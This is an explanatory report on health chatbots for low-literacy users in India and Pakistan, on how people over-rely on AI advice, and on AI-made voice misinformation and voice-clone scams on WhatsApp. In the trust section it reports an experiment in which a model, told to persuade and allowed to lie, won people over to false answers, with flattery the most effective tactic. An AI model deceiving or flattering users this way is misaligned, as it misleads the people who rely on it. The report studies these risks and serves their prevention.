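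Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues built a menstrual health chatbot for WhatsApp with the help of 30 college students in Lahore, Pakistan (*Designing Around Stigma*, 2026). It ran on GPT-4o and drew on answers from a gynaecologist. Thirteen students aged 18 to 22 then used it for two weeks and sent 403 messages, mostly in English, Urdu written in Roman letters, or a mixture of the two.

Students said "after marriage" to mean pregnancy, and one relative had described menopause as the time when women are "no longer excused" from prayer. In private, the students asked the chatbot about pregnancy, urinary infections and sperm, none of which had come up in the group workshops. One asked whether her dental medicine caused bleeding because it was "warm", a traditional idea about how foods and medicines affect the body. The chatbot treated this as a question about temperature. The researchers and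 a doctor monitored the chats and saw no harmful answers, but the test was small, with 13 students over two weeks.

In *Between Myths and Metaphors*, Humayun, Zubair and Mustafa (2025) collected expressions from patients and staff at a charitable hospital in Lahore and turned them into 71 prompts for five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The models struggled with myths and with words that had several meanings. A model that misunderstands a euphemism may fail to recognize an emergency that requires a referral.

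Many women may need help with a sensitive subject even when a chatbot receives few messages about it. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) covers a chatbot in Nepal. Menstruation was the most common topic, at 13% of conversations, and almost no conversations were about sexual violence.

### Why the students preferred text

The Lahore students preferred typing, although people often expect voice to suit new users best. When the researchers offered them ChatGPT's voice feature, most avoided it, and the rest used it only for greetings. One student later said she would hesitate to speak her problems aloud.

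All these students could read. The married women in Maurya's survey in northern India, most of whom had no more than primary schooling, answered more questions by voice than on a web form. A woman who cannot read has to ask aloud and risk being overheard, or not ask at all. Numbered menus would help a little, because she could press a key to choose a topic and listen with the phone to her ear.

Text is not private on a shared phone either. Six of the 13 students shared a phone with a mother or sister. One deleted each message after reading it, one deleted the chat when the study ended, and one archived the chat. The other three kept the messages because the only other person using the phone was a female relative. An operator cannot assume that every woman knows how to delete a chat or has a relative she trusts.

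### Referrals that people can follow

Many chatbots add a written disclaimer that they are not doctors. Someone who cannot read will miss it, and a helper may leave it out. Reading it aloud after every answer would not solve the problem, because a user who hears the same warning every time still cannot tell which answers are dangerous or where to go instead.

The spoken referral must also use words that people know. Myna's chatbot sometimes called a doctor "swaasthya seva pradaata", a formal Hindi phrase for "health service provider" that a health worker said people would not understand. Its audio replies left out some drug names. When a user asked whether condoms cause HIV, the chatbot began with "Yes" and then recommended condoms as protection, so a listener could easily think it had confirmed the myth.

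One HealthBench question came from a woman who had given birth two weeks earlier and was crying every day. She wrote that she did not know how to find therapy or whether she could see a doctor. Myna's chatbot suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation, and told her to consult a doctor. HealthBench's scoring rule called for naming antidepressants. Dey and colleagues reasonably object that a chatbot should not suggest prescription drugs without a consultation, but neither the chatbot's advice nor the names of antidepressants would tell her how to reach a doctor.

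A usable referral includes the name of a nearby place or person, when they are available, what the visit costs and what to bring. It should also include a number that the user can call with one tap, and the option of a female doctor where women want one. A chatbot can provide such local details. Myna's chatbot failed to mention free services when one woman asked about family planning without money, but in the later test it explained that government hospitals fit contraceptive coils free of charge. Somebody has to keep this information up to date, because a woman who wastes a day travelling to a closed clinic may be put off going again.

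Dey and colleagues report that users, especially those with limited literacy, prefer brief next steps and warning signs to detailed guidelines. For the woman with the iron tablets, a spoken reply could first tell her to go to the named health centre today if she faints or cannot keep water down. If she has neither problem, it could suggest taking the tablet with food and asking the village's ASHA (Accredited Social Health Activist), a community health worker, before she stops taking it.

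## Why users believe a wrong answer

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a pregnant woman to stop taking her iron tablets until the baby is born. The mistake harms her only if she believes it. She cannot read the leaflet or compare websites, so she has to judge the answer by how it sounds, which app it arrives in, whose name is on it and how well such advice has served her before, and a wrong answer can seem trustworthy in all four ways.

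### How trust forms without a source to check

Someone who talks fluently about a medicine usually knows something about it, but an AI model writes fluently whether or not it is right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people defer more, but found no direct test of this.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) includes four experiments. In one, some participants discussed a question with a model, while others saw only a line stating its answer. The conversations were much more persuasive. Across the experiments, models argued for false answers about as successfully as for true ones, except when participants were already very confident of their own answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

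A friendly manner also makes a chatbot's wrong answers more believable. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people recruited online six factual questions and a chatbot that was right half the time. Those given a warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often than those given a neutral one.

Both experiments used text, so they cannot show whether a human-sounding voice persuades people more. Some health workers seem to expect that it does. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) let 20 ASHAs in Rajasthan try a chatbot designed only for practising difficult conversations. Several proposed playing its audio to families or asking it for clinical information. If they did, a health worker would be endorsing any mistake that a family heard.

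A familiar app and an organisation's name may lead users to trust a chatbot more than they should. The woman's chat with the chatbot appears next to her chat with her sister. GiveDirectly's recipients in Rwanda had good reason to trust a charity that had given them cash, but the cash was little evidence that its chatbot could answer questions about coughs correctly. Links to outside sources can have a similar effect. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* found that people interviewed in the United States and India largely assumed that a chatbot's answer accurately reflected the sources it linked to.

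People also compare a chatbot with the help they would otherwise get. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026), one ASHA recalls typing 1,000 vaccine vials instead of 100. Her supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues, and she stopped asking about her mistakes. After such an experience, a patient chatbot has an obvious appeal. This preference also appears outside rural India. *New contexts, old heuristics* (2024), a study of young people in Bangalore and New York, most of them familiar with AI, describes participants who trusted ordinary people over official sources because they expected ordinary people to be more honest.

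Experience should eventually correct misplaced trust in a chatbot, but only if people find out when it was wrong. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, 123 students at a US university each discussed five hard reasoning questions with GPT-4.5 and learned the right answer after each conversation. The model persuaded them on the fifth question 95% of the time if it had been right on the first four, and still did so 61% of the time if it had been wrong on all four.

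Without feedback, participants did not learn to tell good advisers from bad ones. They accepted an always-wrong model's answers 48% of the time and an always-right model's answers 38% of the time. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade and allowed it to lie, so an ordinary chatbot would probably mislead people less often.

A few months of use will therefore teach a first-time user little about a chatbot's mistakes if those mistakes never come to light. If the woman with the iron tablets stops taking them, her vomiting may stop within days, which might even seem to confirm the chatbot's advice. Anaemia develops slowly, and she may never connect it with that advice.

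### Measuring reliance

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines over-reliance broadly, as relying on a model beyond what its abilities justify. That includes handing it decisions a person should make. Experiments usually measure something narrower, by giving people a mix of correct and wrong answers and recording which ones they follow.

Over-reliance rate = wrong answers followed / wrong answers received

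Under-reliance rate = correct answers rejected / correct answers received

Calibrated trust = share of correct answers followed − share of wrong answers followed

Calibrated trust is 100 percentage points for someone who follows every correct answer and no wrong ones. It is zero for someone who follows every answer or none. A negative score means the person follows wrong answers more often than correct ones.

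Groups with the same score can differ in safety. A group that follows all correct answers and half the wrong ones scores 50 points, and so does a group that follows half the correct answers and no wrong ones. The second group misses some useful advice but never acts on a mistake. How often people are misled also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If people follow 60% of wrong answers (the over-reliance rate), a chatbot that gets one answer in ten wrong misleads them with six of every 100 answers.

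These rates also count people who already held the mistaken belief before they asked. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by recording answers before and after the AI's advice. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions with help from a model that cited sources. Physicians who first answered wrongly switched to the correct answer 64% of the time when the AI was right, and those who first answered correctly kept their answer 65% of the time when the AI was wrong.

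Citations strongly affected whether physicians kept a correct answer when the AI gave a wrong one. They kept it in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported the AI's answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. The physicians judged the citations themselves, so some may have seen support because the AI's answer had already convinced them. The AI still raised their overall accuracy from 71% to 83%, so a service can make users more accurate on average even if it leads some of them to abandon correct answers.

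### Attitudes to AI in India

The best-known evidence of high trust in AI in India predates ChatGPT. For *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022) interviewed 32 people and surveyed 459. Of the survey respondents, 79.2% indicated that they would accept AI decisions. The researchers call this "AI authority", meaning that people regard AI as entitled to influence their actions without needing much evidence of its abilities.

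Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) had earlier reached a similar view in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, based on interviews with 36 researchers, activists and lawyers. The interviewees described AI as something that Indian government and media aspire to and rarely question. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the two papers share an author and the interviewees were describing other people's attitudes.

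The 79.2% is also a stated attitude, which can differ a lot from behaviour. In *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024), a study in Singapore, people ranked three kinds of fact-checker and said they trusted the government most and AI least. But when they saw fact-check labels, they followed those from AI most closely, with an average score of 0.68, against 0.61 for news outlets and 0.58 for the government.

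Later evidence from India is more mixed than Kapania and colleagues' figure suggests. Nearly half of the urban internet users in IAMAI and Kantar's 2024 survey said they distrusted AI bots' answers, and Video Volunteers' village reporters said they checked what ChatGPT told them. Wadhwa and colleagues found that a single group of people could accept nearly every wrong answer or almost none, depending on who seemed to be speaking.

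### One set of advice in four voices

In August 2024, Wadhwa and colleagues showed pictures of four WhatsApp chatbots to 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan. The women had worked as ASHAs for an average of 15 years, and none had used a chatbot that ran on a large language model. The materials were in Hindi, and a researcher read the instructions aloud.

The chatbots gave the same advice in different voices. For example, each advised giving the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis at birth, or within the first year if the baby missed it.

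- **Info-Bot** had a picture of a robot and stated only the advice.
- **ASHA-Bot** added that 84% of ASHAs in the block gave the vaccine at birth.
- **ASHA-Friend-Bot** attributed the advice to Radhika, an ASHA in the area.
- **Health-Dept-Bot** showed the health department's emblem and cited its guidelines.

Each ASHA compared two pairs of chatbots and picked the one she preferred from each pair. She then read four answers and said whether she would follow them. Two concerned routine matters with a clear answer in her training, and two concerned ambiguous cases in which official guidance clashed with local circumstances. In one ambiguous case, a mother wanted to give birth in a health facility but her family objected. The correct answer advised the ASHA to keep counselling the family, and the wrong one advised her to stop. About half of all the answers were wrong.

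| Chatbot | Times preferred (of 61) | Clear cases: correct advice followed | Clear cases: wrong advice followed | Ambiguous cases: correct advice followed | Ambiguous cases: wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Info-Bot | 22 | 82% | 56% | 86% | 53% |
| ASHA-Bot | 36 | 87% | 57% | 71% | 80% |
| ASHA-Friend-Bot | 53 | 75% | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Health-Dept-Bot | 11 | 90% | 9% | 89% | 7% |

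The ASHAs liked ASHA-Friend-Bot best and over-relied on it most. Calibrated trust in ASHA-Friend-Bot was −15 points in clear cases and −6 in ambiguous ones, compared with 81 and 82 for Health-Dept-Bot, the least popular bot. Differences in under-reliance were small enough to be due to chance.

The interviews help explain why ASHA-Friend-Bot, the favourite, was also the most dangerous. ASHAs normally take a question to another ASHA first, because supervisors are far away or quick to judge. The bot felt like another ASHA, and some women said they could ask it about menstruation or vaginal discharge without embarrassment. In routine cases, its friendly tone made answers feel like confirmation of something they already knew, and one ASHA said her answer was "just a quick yes".

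When users didn't know whether an answer was correct, they relied on the story that came with it. The chatbot wrongly told one woman that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this rule, but the chatbot added that an ASHA (community health worker) from her own health centre had given the same advice. She decided the rule might be new and accepted it.

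Wadhwa and colleagues don't consider this trust irrational. A real colleague knows which referrals work and what local families will accept, and she has to face the people she advises. The chatbot talks like such a colleague, but "Radhika" is not a real person, and nobody is accountable for the advice given under that name.

Health-Dept-Bot's stiff, official language made the women more careful. One woman already knew the right answer, but said she "slowed down and compared" when she saw the official style, and so found the mistake.

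The wording may also have made some mistakes easier to catch. The four chatbots recommended the same action but supported it with different claims, only some of which an ASHA could check against her training. If she has learned that she must keep counselling a family, she can tell that the health department does not advise the opposite, but she has no way to check a story about another ASHA who gave up, which could even be true.

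The groups were small, but going by the percentages, users followed 34 of 36 wrong answers from ASHA-Friend-Bot and 2 of 25 from Health-Dept-Bot, a difference far too large to be chance. The evidence that ambiguity makes over-reliance worse is much weaker. Over-reliance on ASHA-Friend-Bot rose from 90% to 100% only because users rejected two wrong answers in unambiguous cases and none in ambiguous ones, and over-reliance on all four chatbots together rose only from 59% to 62%. However, calibrated trust in ASHA-Bot did fall significantly in ambiguous cases.

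Wadhwa and colleagues did not ask the women what they would have done without advice. Some who agreed to stop counselling a hostile family may already have thought that was sensible. The women also looked at pictures and said what they would do, with no real patient involved. Over months of real use, the friend's stories might begin to sound scripted, and the official voice might become routine and lose its effect.

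The researchers suggest using a friendly voice for general questions and an official one for doses and referrals, or telling a peer's story followed by the guideline, but they tested neither approach. An official voice protects people only if they know what officials recommend. A pregnant woman who has never seen the guidelines has nothing to compare the answer with, and may trust it because it carries an official emblem.

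### Pictures meant to explain a prediction

Another common suggestion is to have the AI show its reasons. *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value* (Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of this with 35 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh. Each worker photographed a baby doll that the researchers had coloured yellow. A mock-up app with fixed results then displayed a diagnosis of jaundice and two pictures explaining it. The pictures imitated LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods for marking the parts of an image that influenced a model's prediction.

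All the workers struggled to interpret the pictures. They thought the marked areas showed where the baby had jaundice, rather than which parts had led to the prediction. Some thought SHAP's row of three images, which compared possible diagnoses, showed one baby getting sicker. When they weren't interpreting the pictures, they understood that jaundice affects the whole body.

Some of the confusion probably came from the design. The researchers had replaced the usual red and green to avoid suggesting danger, and marked the areas that influenced the prediction in yellow, the colour of jaundiced skin. They also chose areas where yellowing appears as the disease gets worse. The marked areas were therefore almost the same as those where symptoms appear, so the workers' reading was natural.

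In the study by Okolo and colleagues, most workers already trusted the app, and the pictures strengthened that trust even though few could explain them. Workers compared the app to a thermometer or a blood pressure monitor, and one said that "a machine can never be wrong". When the pictures contradicted what they knew about jaundice, they doubted their own knowledge. The study did not compare correct and wrong diagnoses, so it does not show how often workers relied on the app when it was wrong.

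The health workers still wanted explanations, so that they could learn from them and convince parents that a diagnosis was not arbitrary. So an explanation that a worker misunderstands could make a wrong diagnosis more convincing to the family as well.

### Does low literacy cause over-trust?

Educated users often believe wrong answers from AI too, which suggests that a lack of schooling is not the main cause, despite the common assumption that it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table compares the radiologists with the other groups.

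| Group | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Least experienced radiologists | Correct readings, with correct and with wrong suggestions | 80% and 20% |
| Most experienced radiologists | Correct readings, with correct and with wrong suggestions | 82% and 46% |
| Physicians in dermatology | Gave up a correct answer when the AI was wrong | 35% |
| US students | Won over by a model that had just been wrong four times | 61% |
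| ASHAs using Info-Bot | Followed wrong advice, clear and ambiguous cases together | 55% |

The tasks and measures differ too much to rank the groups by how much they over-rely on AI. But over-reliance is clearly common among people who read very well, so it does not require low literacy. If people with low literacy do over-rely more, the cause could be low literacy itself or several other things that often accompany it.

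**Literacy.** Wadhwa and colleagues found that more educated ASHAs tended to follow less of the wrong advice, but the effect was not significant. Only about eight of the 61 had a middle-school education or less, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. FactShala's study of internet users in India found that people fell for misinformation regardless of education, age or gender. That study covered misinformation in general, not AI answers.

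**Experience with AI.** Most of the health workers in Uttar Pradesh had not heard of AI, which may explain why they compared it to a thermometer. Among Yazan and colleagues' online participants, those who knew more about chatbots answered more accurately when the chatbot was wrong. Knowledge of chatbots seems more useful than general schooling, and people can gain it without learning to read.

**Age and knowledge of the subject.** Age had no significant effect on the ASHAs either. Less experienced ASHAs followed 97% of ASHA-Friend-Bot's advice, and more experienced ones were about 15% less trusting, but this difference could also be due to chance. The radiologists' results fit the same pattern. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. A mother who has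 raised four children may spot bad advice about a fever that a graduate expecting her first baby would accept.

**Access to a second opinion.** The same review reports that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to check. Low literacy could therefore increase over-reliance without making anyone more gullible, because someone who cannot read has fewer ways to check an answer. Being able to check is not enough, though. Yazan and colleagues recorded which websites their participants opened and found that some checked every answer while others checked none. Consulting another AI was associated with higher accuracy, but searching the web was not. WhatsApp users in India have no general-purpose AI other than Meta AI to consult inside the app.

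The woman with the iron tablets can still ask other people whether the answer is right. Her nephew has read only the first paragraph of the same answer, so his agreement adds little. The village's ASHA (community health worker) would be a much better check, unless she also asks a chatbot.

None of these studies compares how people who can read and people who cannot respond to the same spoken answers. The ASHAs had little or no experience with AI, but they had health training, and nearly nine in ten had gone beyond middle school. Their results may not apply to people who cannot read, who would miss written warnings as well as misleading citations and the small print on an official emblem. People who cannot read might also rely more on the voice, which the ASHAs never heard.

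## False and fraudulent voice messages

The woman can also get wrong advice about the iron tablets from a person's voice message, with no chatbot involved. Suppose her sister-in-law forwards a voice note from a stranger with a local accent: "Sister, listen carefully. My cousin works at the district hospital. This batch of iron tablets is harming babies. Tell every pregnant woman you know." This example is invented, but it follows the pattern of real messages. She can understand all of it without her nephew's help, unlike the chatbot's four paragraphs.

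### Why voice notes carry false claims well

WhatsApp said in 2022 that its users sent an average of 7 billion voice notes a day, according to *Audio misinformation on WhatsApp* (El-Masri, Riedl and Woolley, 2022). People are used to getting news from friends this way. The same paper cites research in which people found audio messages on WhatsApp more credible than text or images. Speech carries accent and emotion, and *Navigating misinformation in voice messages* (Hartwig, Sandler and Reuter, 2024) points to evidence that listeners pay more attention to how something is said than to what is said.

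Forwarding a voice note hides where it came from. A recording about iron tablets, for example, can arrive under a sister-in-law's name with nothing to show who made it, when or where. A sceptical relative could paste a suspicious text message into a search engine, but would have to transcribe a recording first, which would be difficult even with speech recognition because the software makes errors.

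End-to-end encryption prevents WhatsApp and outside fact-checkers from seeing how far a false recording has spread, so researchers have to join groups or ask people to donate their chats.

Maros and colleagues, cited by El-Masri and colleagues, studied more than 20,000 voice notes in public groups in Brazil and found that they spread more slowly than text messages, though sad or negative voice notes were more popular than others. Voice notes may have an advantage because people believe them rather than because they spread quickly.

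Who forwards a message also affects whether people believe it. For *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa's 2024 Elections*, Gondwe (2025) collected 22,384 messages of all kinds from 47 politically active groups. Members treated messages from group administrators and respected people as credible, whether or not they were accurate. In Gondwe's view, seeing the same claim in several groups also made it more believable. Of the messages identified as false or misleading, 41% appealed to fear, 32% appealed to identity and 27% imitated journalism. A mother-in-law or village health worker could give a recording the same kind of authority, though family chats differ from political groups.

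### Thirty-five voice notes from Lebanon

El-Masri and colleagues give the most detailed account of how misleading voice notes are built. Between October 2019 and October 2020, El-Masri, then working as a journalist in Beirut, followed an extended family's WhatsApp group, a journalists' group and 14 public news groups. During that year Lebanon went through mass protests, an economic collapse, the pandemic and the explosion at Beirut's port. El-Masri saved 66 voice notes that had appeared in both public and private groups, and fact-checking showed that 31 were accurate and 35 were misleading.

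The misleading ones mostly followed the same order, whatever their subject.

1. **A greeting.** All 35 speakers began as if talking to someone they knew, for example by asking after the family.
2. **A reason to believe the speaker.** All 35 speakers claimed to be an insider, an expert or an eyewitness. About half were insiders, who typically had a relative or friend in an important institution. Eyewitnesses were most common when violence had just happened or seemed close.
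3. **An emotional tone.** Slightly more than half of the speakers sounded afraid, about a third sounded panicked and a fifth sounded angry. Frightened speakers lowered their voices, while panicked ones spoke faster and louder.
4. **The false claim.** Every note also blamed or warned against some group, such as a rival party or a foreign power.
5. **A request to pass it on.** Only a third included one, although all 35 had circulated widely.

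The invented message about iron tablets has most of these features. The cousin at the hospital is the easiest part to question, because a listener who cannot read can still ask for the cousin's name.

El-Masri and colleagues did not analyse the 31 accurate voice notes in the same way, so the pattern they found in misleading notes may not distinguish those notes from accurate ones. A real witness to an explosion would also greet friends, sound frightened and say "I saw it". A person who learned to distrust every urgent recording might ignore a real warning. The sample is also small and comes from one country in crisis.

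In Germany, Hartwig and colleagues listed 35 possible warning signs in a voice message and wrote a program that looks for them automatically. The 20 members of the public who tried it found signs related to the content or the speaker more useful than abstract properties of the recording. This is encouraging for people who cannot read, because they can ask aloud who is speaking and how that person knows what they claim.

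### What AI adds

The Lebanese recordings date from before convincing AI voices were cheap and widely available, so people can make false voice notes without AI. AI gives them three more abilities.

The first is cloning, which means making software speak in a particular person's voice. A short clip from a social media video or a voicemail can be enough, according to BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organisation. Cloning helps deceive listeners only if they know the voice. It would have added little to the Lebanese recordings, because most of the people who heard them didn't know the speakers.

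Easy translation may matter more for rumours. One person can write a script and have software read it in many languages and accents. BOOM reported that during the 2025 election in the Indian state of Bihar, politicians appeared to speak in dialects they had never recorded in.

AI can also hold the conversation, as FormBharo does with new and expectant mothers. A fraudster could combine similar components to ask for a bank code and call many people at once without hiring callers.

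Discussions of "deepfakes" often mix AI-made audio with older kinds of deception, which need different remedies.

| Message | What is false | What an AI-voice detector could find |
|---|---|---|
| A person records a false claim | The claim | Nothing |
| A real clip with a false description | The place, date or people named | Nothing |
| A real video with an AI-made voice | The words | The added voice |
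| A recording made entirely with AI | The speaker, and often the claim | The whole recording |

An AI-made voice can also tell the truth, as when a health service reads out correct advice.

### How common AI-made audio is

The best counts for India come from donated chats. *WhatsApp Explorer* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) describes how a field worker helps a volunteer link their WhatsApp account to a research tool, which copies messages from the larger groups the volunteer has agreed to share and removes personal details. The researchers leave out one-to-one chats and small groups to protect privacy, so the data cannot show fraud aimed at one person.

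Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse* draws on messages donated by about 400 people in Indian villages. Garimella selected over 2,000 items, from more than a million, that WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023, and people checked each one by hand. Fewer than a dozen, or at most about half a percent, were made with AI. These were mainly images and videos, such as pictures of a supposed new railway station in Ayodhya.

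This is good evidence that AI-made content was rare among viral messages in those villages in 2023. It is weaker evidence about audio, because a good AI voice is harder to recognise than a strange-looking picture. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and the figure is three years old.

*Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models* draws on 5.5 million messages that Nemani and Garimella gathered from 3,127 people in Uttar Pradesh between April and September 2024, a period that included the national election. About 1% of the messages had been forwarded many times. The analysis covered text, images and videos but not voice notes, so it cannot update the findings on voice messages from an earlier, much smaller study.

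Fact-checkers see more AI-made material because people send them things that already look suspicious. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit runs a tipline, a WhatsApp number to which anyone in India can forward audio or video that they suspect is AI-made. Raina (2024), who heads the unit, reports in *Year of elections* that it received hundreds of different files in its first months, most of them videos. During the 2024 election, the unit saw few full deepfakes, more real videos with an AI-made soundtrack, and many crude edits that used AI only for the voice. Raina gives no percentages, but the voice was evidently often the only part made with AI.

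*BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that 219 of BOOM's 1,067 fact-checks in 2025 (20.5%) concerned AI-made content, up from 108 of roughly 1,300 (8.35%) in 2024. Of the 219, 78 concerned "slop", or mass-produced filler such as pictures of celebrities at a religious festival. BOOM chooses what to check, so these figures do not show what share of false messages in India are AI-made. The report does not count audio separately.

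### AI in recent elections

The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Deepfakes during elections* (2024) calls deepfakes a "cornerstone" of India's 2024 election, while Garimella counted fewer than a dozen AI items. The two describe different things, since parties can make a great deal of AI content without much of it going viral in village WhatsApp groups. Garimella argues that distribution matters more than production, and that India's ruling party already had a large network for spreading messages made by people.

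Later state elections don't show AI replacing older methods either. Of the 77 fact-checks BOOM published about the 2025 election in Bihar, Chowdhury attributes nine to deepfakes of political leaders and 16 to claims of vote theft. One false claim in Delhi needed no AI, only a video of a dog attack in Thailand that was said to show a Delhi neighbourhood.

The best-known cases from 2026 are videos. Outlook India's *Manufacturing Reality* describes a fake news bulletin that imitated a known presenter's face and voice before the election in Assam. In West Bengal, a video that spread through WhatsApp groups appeared to show a politician discussing a deal worth 10 billion rupees to split the Muslim vote. Sarkar and Mittal's *Electoral Integrity in the Age of Deepfakes* reports that AI editing had apparently altered only parts of it. Partly altered recordings are especially hard to judge because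 a listener who recognises the real voice may trust the altered parts too.

Gondwe describes groups in South Africa as saturated with AI-made content before the 2024 election, but does not say what share of content overall was AI-made. The examples include a video of Joe Biden threatening sanctions and audio clips in which the opposition leader Julius Malema seemed to call for land to be taken back from white South Africans. Many of the Malema clips built on real events. Gondwe also cites reports of doctored audio on WhatsApp during Kenya's 2022 election. These cases show that AI-made voices circulate in African elections, but not how common they are.

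### Fraud by phone and voice message

Voice fraud can do harm by deceiving one person, whereas a rumour has to convince many to have much effect. In the "family emergency" scam that BOOM describes, the fraudster uses a cloned voice of a child or other relative to beg for money. The victim hears a familiar voice in distress and has little time to think. Hanging up and ringing the relative's usual number is a good defence that requires no reading, but it fails if the relative doesn't answer or the household has only one phone.

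In a "digital arrest", callers pose as police or other officials, accuse the victim of a crime and keep them on the line until they pay. The victim has never heard the officer before, so the caller doesn't need to clone a voice. *Protecting vulnerable audiences is at the heart of AI Safety efforts* (Kotsovinos, 2025) lists digital arrest and voice cloning as separate tactics of organised networks in India. Kotsovinos, a Google vice-president, says these networks pursue high-value transactions. Poorer users might therefore be less attractive targets, except after a cash grant or a harvest.

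In many African countries, people keep and send money through accounts tied to their phone numbers. A fraudster may claim to have sent money by mistake and ask for it back, or pose as an agent and ask for the account's secret code. Someone who cannot read the payment message has to trust the caller or ask a helper to read it. These scams work without AI, but AI could make the calls cheaper and more fluent in local languages.

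The scale of AI voice fraud is hard to measure. Organiser's *Deepfakes & financial cybercrime* (2026) repeats a finding that 47% of Indian adults have been the victim of an AI voice or deepfake scam or know someone who has, compared with 25% worldwide. Because this figure includes people who only know a victim, one scam can add many people to it. The article also reports that 83% of Indian victims of AI voice scams lost money, and that almost half lost more than 50,000 rupees, which is at least half a year's income for the families of the college students in Telangana. But victims may not know whether AI was involved, because it is hard to tell a cloned voice from a good impression on a bad line.

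Truecaller, an app that identifies and blocks unwanted calls, flagged about 41.7 billion spam calls to its 320 million users in India, or roughly 130 each, according to The Mainstream's *Truecaller report flags sharp rise in AI-powered voice scams*. The count covers all spam calls, not just the AI voice scams in the headline. Neither this count nor the survey is an official record of losses or measures how much money AI helped to steal. Police totals for cyber fraud would not measure this either unless investigators recorded how each caller's voice was produced.

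Victims may also doubt that reporting a fraud will help. GSMA (2025) subtitled its survey of about 500 people in India "More Reporting, Less Trust in Outcomes".

### Forwarding limits

WhatsApp limits how many chats a person can forward a message or voice note to at once. Tech Policy Press points out that this makes it laborious to send something to every contact. WhatsApp also adds a "forwarded many times" label once a message has passed through at least five forwards. Gondwe cites studies from Latin America and Asia in which limits and labels reduced the spread of viral messages, but adds that propagandists adapt quickly.

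Forwarding limits protect people who can read and people who cannot equally, because users do not have to notice or understand them. The label is less useful to people who cannot read. They could learn to recognise WhatsApp's double arrow, but it means only that a message has been widely shared, and nearly half of the widely shared Lebanese voice notes were accurate. Forwarding limits do nothing against a fraudster who calls one person.

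### Tiplines

A tipline suits voice notes well because anyone who already forwards recordings to her family can use it, once somebody has saved the number for her. Since April 2024, people in India have been able to forward audio to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit on WhatsApp, according to Meta's *MCA's WhatsApp Helpline* (2024).

The unit's staff review each file and, if they suspect AI was used, run it through several AI detectors. If at least three detectors indicate manipulation, outside specialists examine the file. The unit then publishes a report and sends it to the person who asked. It has also alerted the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, which banned some users.

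Sending a request to the tipline is easier than using its reply, which is a detailed report. A person who cannot read would need a short spoken answer in her own language. The tipline does offer short videos in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu on recognising AI-made media. A careful investigation also takes time, and a parent who believes that a child has been arrested will not wait for it.

Listeners may also misunderstand the unit's findings. The unit checks whether a recording is synthetic or authentic, not whether its claim is true. If a real person recorded the warning about iron tablets, "authentic" would be correct, but telling a pregnant woman so would be dangerous because she might believe the warning. The unit reduces this risk by including fact-checks from its 12 partner organisations in its replies. A spoken reply should address the claim first ("the tablets are safe") and mention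 the voice afterwards, if at all. Trials have tested whether such corrections change what people believe.

### Audio detectors

Detection software has particular trouble with sound. Raina reports that the tools are less accurate when speech is mixed with background noise or music, whether in a voice note or a video. A plea for money can easily last less than ten seconds, and Rakesh Dubbudu, founder of the fact-checking organisation Factly, says in Magzter's *Inside India's Attempt to Tame Deepfakes* that existing detectors cannot conclusively identify AI-made video clips that short.

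WhatsApp recordings are often noisy, compressed and in local languages, which may reduce the accuracy of deepfake detectors as much as it does that of speech recognition. India's government has introduced two detection tools, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, according to IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026). Any detector's accuracy figure is a poor guide to how well it works for Bhojpuri speakers unless the test included forwarded Bhojpuri voice notes.

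Even an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms when AI-made voices are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a detector catches 90% of AI-made voices and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. In the table, six AI-made recordings per 1,000 is close to the highest share of AI content of any kind consistent with Garimella's count, and 200 per 1,000 is close to the AI share of BOOM's fact-checks.

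| 1,000 recordings | AI-made | Correct warnings | False alarms | Warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral messages | 6 | about 5 | about 50 | 10% |
| Clips sent to fact-checkers | 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |

The same software could therefore help a tipline but be a nuisance on everybody's phone. Requiring three detectors to agree reduces false alarms, but by less if background noise confuses them all in the same way. No AI detector would flag a recording of a real person making a false claim.

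### Scam warnings on phones

Google's Scam Detection monitors phone calls as they happen and warns the user of likely scams. Kotsovinos says it analyzes calls entirely on the phone, without recording them or sending data to Google. It could in principle catch a digital arrest scam whether or not the caller used AI, because it checks for scams rather than synthetic voices.

Few first-time users will benefit soon from Google's protection feature for phone calls. As of November 2025, Google was introducing it in India on its own Pixel phones, and handset prices already keep many people offline. The feature is off by default, so someone has to find the setting and turn it on. It covers only calls from unknown numbers, and a beep tells both people on the call that it is active. Google's announcement does not list the languages it works in and describes protection for phone calls, not voice notes.

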